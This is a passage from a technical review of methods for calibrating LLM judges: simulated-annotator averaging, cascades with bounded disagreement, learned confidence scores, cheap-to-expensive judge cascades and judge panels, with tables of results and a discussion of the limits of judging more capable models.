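2. Give the judge the same new pair of responses five times. Each prompt includes one annotator's examples and asks the judge to predict that annotator's choice.
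3. Average the five probabilities for each response. The response with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence.

The result is a linear pool of five prompts to the same model. The table compares the pool's ECE with that of the judge's ordinary token probability. AlpacaEval contains pairs of chatbot answers, and TL;DR contains pairs of summaries.

| Judge | AlpacaEval: token probability | AlpacaEval: simulated annotators | TL;DR: token probability | TL;DR: simulated annotators |
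|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.217 | 0.095 | 0.196 | 0.039 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.293 | 0.058 | 0.228 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.374 | 0.075 | 0.306 | 0.103 |

Most of the improvement does not depend on imitating real people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' preferences with coin flips, GPT-4-turbo's ECE still fell to 0.113 on AlpacaEval (85% of the full reduction) and 0.079 on TL;DR (75%). The random examples may also have confused the judge and lowered its confidence directly, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

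Averaging more prompts improved deferral only slightly. On Chatbot Arena, a set of real conversations, the full system kept 60.9% of its verdicts with one simulated annotator and 63.2% with five, while the API cost more than quadrupled.

### From a confidence score to a guarantee

The user chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and the acceptable chance $\delta$ of exceeding it. The system then uses labelled pairs, 500 in most of the experiments, to set the threshold:

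1. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999.
2. Count the $n$ labelled pairs on which the judge's confidence reaches the threshold, and the $k$ of these on which it disagrees with most annotators.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate:

$$\hat R^+ = \sup\left\{R : \Pr\left(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k\right) \ge \delta\right\}.$$

4. If the bound is at most $\alpha$, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

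Suppose $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of 200 pairs, the bound is 8.8% and the threshold passes. If it disagrees on 3 of 50, the observed rate is also 6%, but the bound is 12.9% and the threshold fails. Even with no disagreements, a threshold needs at least 22 pairs to pass.

A cascade runs the cheapest judge first and passes its uncertain cases to the next one. Each later judge gets its own threshold, fitted only on the labelled pairs that the earlier judges passed on. With three judges, each threshold has at most a $\delta/3$ chance of exceeding the limit, so the chance that any of them does is at most $\delta$. If a case is still uncertain after the last judge, the system gives no verdict.

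The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of labelled pairs, the system will agree with the human majority on at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the verdicts it keeps. This share is an average over all the verdicts it keeps, so agreement can be much lower on one type of question. The guarantee also sets no minimum on how many verdicts the system keeps, and it assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

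Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with $\delta$ set to 0.1.

| Dataset and target agreement | System | Verdicts kept | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | GPT-4, threshold 0.90 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| TL;DR, 90% | GPT-4, threshold from observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| TL;DR, 90% | Cascade with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |
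| Chatbot Arena, 85% | GPT-4, threshold 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | GPT-4, threshold from observed rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | Cascade with the upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value failed because that confidence was too high. Choosing the lowest threshold at which the observed disagreement met the limit failed about half the time, because a sample can understate the true disagreement rate as easily as overstate it. The cascade kept about as many verdicts as GPT-4 did with that fitted threshold, but it met the target reliably and used GPT-4 for only 43.5% of the kept verdicts on TL;DR and 17.5% on Chatbot Arena.

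The cases where the system gave no verdict were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on those cases, compared with 90.2% on the cases it decided. A single human reviewer is therefore less reliable on the cases the system defers.

### Learning the confidence ranking

The search for a threshold works best if disagreement with people falls steadily as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found exceptions in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*. With Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena, for example, raising the threshold on the averaged confidence sometimes lowered agreement with people.

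Their remedy is to train a small neural network to produce the confidence score. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities under every possible selection of each simulated annotator's examples. With five annotators and five examples each, that makes 155 prompts for every pair of responses, compared with five for the plain average. The network learns from comparisons between a case $i$ on which the judge agreed with people and a case $j$ on which it did not. The loss for each comparison is

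$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(C_i - C_j - \gamma)/0.1}\right),$$

where $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the network's confidence scores and $\gamma$ is the margin, the gap that training tries to create between them. A second term in the training objective penalises large weights, and the penalty grows as $\gamma$ shrinks. Training adjusts $\gamma$ to balance the two, because a wide gap is hard to achieve and a narrow one makes the ranking less likely to hold on new data.

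The learned score ordered cases better. For Qwen2.5-72B on AlpacaEval, the share of comparisons in the wrong order fell from 39.2% to 27.1%. The next table shows how often two cascades met a target of 85% agreement. The first uses Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, and the second uses Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. HH-RLHF is a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

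| Dataset | First cascade: averaged score | First cascade: learned score | Second cascade: averaged score | Second cascade: learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 72.8% | 82.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 64.3% |

The learned score raised the success rate in all eight tests and never reduced the number of verdicts kept. But the procedure is supposed to succeed at least 90% of the time, and the learned score reached that level only in the two tests where the average already had.

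A poor ranking should not cause such failures, because the guarantee doesn't depend on ranking quality. The search starts at the strictest threshold and moves down. To end at a threshold whose true disagreement rate is above the limit, it must get past the first such threshold, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. A poor ranking makes the search stop early, so fewer verdicts are kept. Noise in the test samples could explain success rates slightly below 90%, but not the 0% success rate of plain token probabilities over 1,000 runs on HH-RLHF. Since Jin and colleagues split each dataset at random, their implementation may have departed from the exact test.

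### A cheap judge backed by GPT-6

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no explanation. It costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra. When comparing two responses, JEV judges them in both orders and takes its confidence from the average of the two results.

The main comparison covers 1,500 preference pairs from RewardBench, 350 harder pairs from JudgeBench, and 3,000 answers from HaluEval that the judges checked against evidence.

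| JEV's confidence | Items | JEV right | GPT-6 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or above | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Below 0.9 | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |

GPT-6 is therefore worth its price mainly on the cases where JEV is unsure. When JEV judged each pair once, it had a confidence of 0.9 or more in 21% of its errors on RewardBench and 12% on JudgeBench. For GPT-6, the shares were 41% and 25%.

These shares make JEV look safer than it is. On JudgeBench, 12% of JEV's 75 errors were confident, which is nine errors, and 25% of GPT-6's 24 errors were, which is six. JEV was this confident on only 138 pairs and was wrong on 6.5% of them, while GPT-6 was this confident on about 300 and was wrong on 2.0%. On RewardBench, JEV had the lower rate, at 2.1% compared with 3.5% for GPT-6.

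Li and colleagues fixed a threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs, then tested a cascade from JEV to GPT-6 on 1,610 others. The cascade escalated 31.5% of these pairs and was right on 93.4% of the full 1,610, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone. It cost 41% as much as GPT-6. The gain in accuracy came from RewardBench. On JudgeBench, the cascade escalated 65% of pairs and was 0.7 points less accurate than GPT-6, a difference that could be due to chance.

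Averaging the two orders hardly changed JEV's ability to rank its errors (AUROC 0.863 before, 0.858 after), because JEV seldom reversed a confident verdict when the order changed. It improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC much more, from 0.817 to 0.905, since about half of that model's reversals occurred at high confidence. In a separate test with four responses to choose from, averaging JEV's probabilities over four orders raised its ECE from 0.046 to 0.106. The theory predicts this increase for members that are already close to calibrated, though the test had only 100 questions.

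### Confident judges at chance level

JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 also judged longer prose for false statements. Some texts were summaries that came with the source document, and others were general answers with nothing to check them against. Human annotators found a false statement in half the general answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Right on summaries | Right on general answers | Average confidence on general answers |
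|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 69.8% | 53.5% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 69.0% | 54.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.3% | 56.0% | 0.96 |

All three judges were overconfident by about 40 points on the general answers. JEV's confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong (AUROC 0.498), so no threshold could have improved its results.

Wrong labels may account for part of this. The texts come from HaluEval. In the question-answering part of that dataset, a human check of 26 answers that both JEV and GPT-6 had supposedly misjudged found that the evidence did not support 24 of the labels.

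### Voting, fusing and fitting a panel

Li and colleagues left averaging JEV's and GPT-6's probabilities for future work. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) combined different judges in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using the 350 pairs in JudgeBench. They compared several kinds of vote with a method they call fusing, in which one language model reads every judge's verdict, stated confidence and explanation, then gives its own verdict and confidence.

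| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge, stated confidence (Qwen3-235B) | 77.4% | 0.118 |
| Majority vote | 80.0% | 0.108 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 80.0% | 0.104 |
| Vote weighted by entropy | 81.7% | 0.085 |
| Fusing by Qwen3-235B | 86.3% | 0.064 |
| Fusing by DeepSeek-R1 | 68.6% | 0.214 |
| Fusing by GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.441 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone, sampled ten times | 85.4% | 0.072 |

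The choice of fuser mattered more than the choice between fusing and voting. Only four of the 12 fusers were more accurate than a majority vote, and only those four had a lower ECE. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were worse calibrated as fusers than as single judges, and DeepSeek-R1 was also less accurate.

Given the last row, there is little evidence that a panel is necessary. DeepSeek-R1's confidence in that row was the share of its ten verdicts that agreed with the majority, and the best fuser got only three more pairs right than DeepSeek-R1. But repeated sampling made GPT-4o's calibration worse, raising its ECE from 0.393 to 0.471, because GPT-4o tended to repeat its mistakes.

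Tian and colleagues picked the best fuser on the same pairs they used to score it. They also did not apply temperature scaling, so their results don't show how much this simple correction would have improved a single judge or a vote.

A developer who has labelled cases can use them to fit a rule for combining judges' verdicts. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compares two kinds of rule for a pool of seven judges. The simple rules average the verdicts or give each judge a weight, and a few also use weights for pairs of judges. The other kind is a table with a separate probability for every combination of verdicts. The table can represent any pattern, such as two judges who are reliable only when they disagree with a third. But seven judges with two possible verdicts each produce 128 combinations, and many may never occur among a few hundred labelled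 cases.

The simple rules had lower squared error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and label budget, and the difference was clearly larger than chance in 11. (Lower is better in the table below. SummEval consists of graded summaries, and LLMBar tests whether judges can tell which response follows an instruction.)

| Dataset | Labels for fitting | Table | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 | 0.0259 | 0.0238 |
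| RewardBench | 800 | 0.0251 | 0.0225 |
| LLMBar | 20 | 0.2257 | 0.2285 |
| LLMBar | 300 | 0.2031 | 0.1857 |
| SummEval | 32 | 0.0559 | 0.0511 |
| SummEval | 800 | 0.0454 | 0.0435 |
| Chatbot Arena | 50 | 0.2395 | 0.2383 |
| Chatbot Arena | 400 | 0.2331 | 0.2324 |

Always forecasting 0.5 on Chatbot Arena would score 0.25, so even the better rule learned little about which answer people would prefer. The label counts also leave out another 200 to 600 labels per dataset, which Zhu and colleagues used to order the judges and choose among the fitted rules. On artificial data in which the right answer depended on a pattern across six judges, the table eventually performed best, and its error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 with 1,024. For real panels, Zhu and colleagues advise starting with one strong judge and a few simple rules, and adding complexity only if it helps on held-out labels.

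### Where an expert's label helps

A judge can be unsure because it doesn't know what experts would say, or because the experts themselves disagree. More expert labels help only in the first case. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two with a model of the unknown distribution of expert opinion, $p$. The judge's prediction counts as a number of imaginary labels, which a regression estimates from past cases, and real labels are added to these. If $m$ is the resulting average estimate of $p$, then

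$$H(m) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{experts disagree}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{judge is ignorant}}.$$

This is the same split as for the entropy of a linear pool, with the possible values of $p$ in place of the members. Suppose a judge predicts that experts will divide equally between two answers, and its prediction carries as much weight as five labels. Total entropy is 0.693 and the ignorance term is 0.090. If ten real labels then split five to five, total entropy stays at 0.693 but the ignorance term falls to 0.032. A system that escalates on total entropy would give the case the same priority as before.

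Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. The judge, GPT-5.6-terra, predicted how annotators would divide, and each case started with zero to ten known labels. Escalating the 10% of cases with the highest ignorance removed 15.0 units of prediction error, compared with 8.2 when cases were chosen by total entropy. But choosing the cases with the fewest labels removed 14.3. The regression estimates of the judge's trustworthiness were about the same for every case, so the ranking depended mostly on how many labels each case already had.

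The judge's stated confidence was useless for this purpose. In a separate test, the judge predicted rolls of weighted three-sided dice. Its average confidence was 90.9 out of 100 when it had no information about a die, but 14.8 when it had a detailed description and its predictions were almost perfect.

### Labels, gains and new inputs

| Study | Labels used | Comparison with a single judge | New kinds of input |
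|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | 392 to 500 per dataset, plus examples for prompts | Similar coverage to GPT-4, but met the target far more often | Met the target on answers from unseen models, with lower coverage |
| Jin and colleagues | 500 per dataset, plus about 3,000 for training | No calibrated single judge | Trained a new network for each dataset and judge |
| Li and colleagues | 96 at first, then 100 for each new task | 0.9 points above GPT-6 at first, then equal to it | Needed a stricter threshold for each new task |
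| Tian and colleagues | None for fitting | 0.9 points above one judge sampled ten times | Not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues | 220 to 1,400 per dataset | Mainly compared rules for combining judges | Fitted new rules for each dataset |
| Lail | Up to 10 per case | Used one judge throughout | Not tested |

A hundred labels were enough for Li and colleagues because they set a more modest goal than Jung and colleagues. Their rule limits how much accuracy the cascade loses relative to GPT-6, so it allows any mistake that GPT-6 would also make. On each labelled pair, let $d$ be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. The rule picks the lowest threshold for which

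$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02,$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean of $d$, $s_d$ is its standard deviation and $n$ is the number of labelled pairs. In simulations with about 100 labels, the cascade lost more than two points about 5% of the time under this rule. When the rule used $\bar d$ alone, it did so about 45% of the time.

Jung and colleagues tested their thresholds on unseen models by fitting them on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. At a target of 85% agreement, 91.0% of runs still succeeded, and the share of verdicts kept was 55.4% instead of 63.2%. The result is encouraging, but the test was mild because the users' questions still came from the same source.

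Larger changes require new thresholds. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, the JEV cascade needed no escalation on RewardBench, a threshold of 0.8 on HaluEval and one of 0.99 on JudgeBench. Temperatures fitted on small samples were just as specific to the task, and they raised JEV's log loss on new pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench.

A change in writing style alone can make high confidence less reliable. Among JEV's verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or above, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was the more elaborately written one, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was.

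### Judging a more capable model

None of these studies tests a judge on work that is too hard for both the judge and the people who supply the labels. The closest evidence comes from tasks that are hard for JEV but not for GPT-6. Li and colleagues ran their cascade live on 570 pairs from two new sets of such tasks, including mathematics, code and science questions. JEV alone was right on 76.1% of them. The cascade escalated 74% of the pairs and was right on 90.2%, the same as GPT-6.

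JEV's low confidence correctly indicated that the task was too hard for it, but the good result depended on having GPT-6 to take over. A developer evaluating the most capable model available has no stronger judge, so people would have to settle the hardest cases, which make up about three quarters of the total. A stronger judge also can't correct errors it shares with the first. On 311 items that at least ten of 13 other judges got wrong, JEV and GPT-6 were each right on only 9.6%, although many of the labels on those items are doubtful.

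A shortage of labels weakens the guarantee as well as the cascade. If experts can label only easy cases, the labelled sample won't represent the cases the judge will face. Among pairs where its confidence was 0.9 or more, JEV was wrong on 1.8% in RewardBench and 5.7% in JudgeBench, so a limit checked on RewardBench could fail badly on JudgeBench, which is harder.

Unreliable labels are also a problem because the guarantee covers only agreement with them. Suppose a judge agrees with the labels on 90% of the verdicts it keeps, and 10% of the labels for those verdicts are wrong. On questions with two possible answers, the judge's true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It would be 80% if the judge made the same mistakes as the annotators, which is plausible if a persuasive wrong answer misleads both.

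Using the judge to supplement a small number of true labels also has limits. Lail cites a theoretical result by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) on measuring a model's performance with both judge verdicts and true labels. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can at best halve the number of true labels needed.

One of the two new sets of tasks in the live JEV test got its labels from programs that check answers to mathematics, coding and similar problems, so the labels did not rely on human judgment. A developer could use such labels to set thresholds even for answers that few people could verify, as long as a program can check a representative sample of them. Programs usually cannot check long prose with no reference answer, and on such prose the judges did little better than chance, with an average confidence above 0.9.
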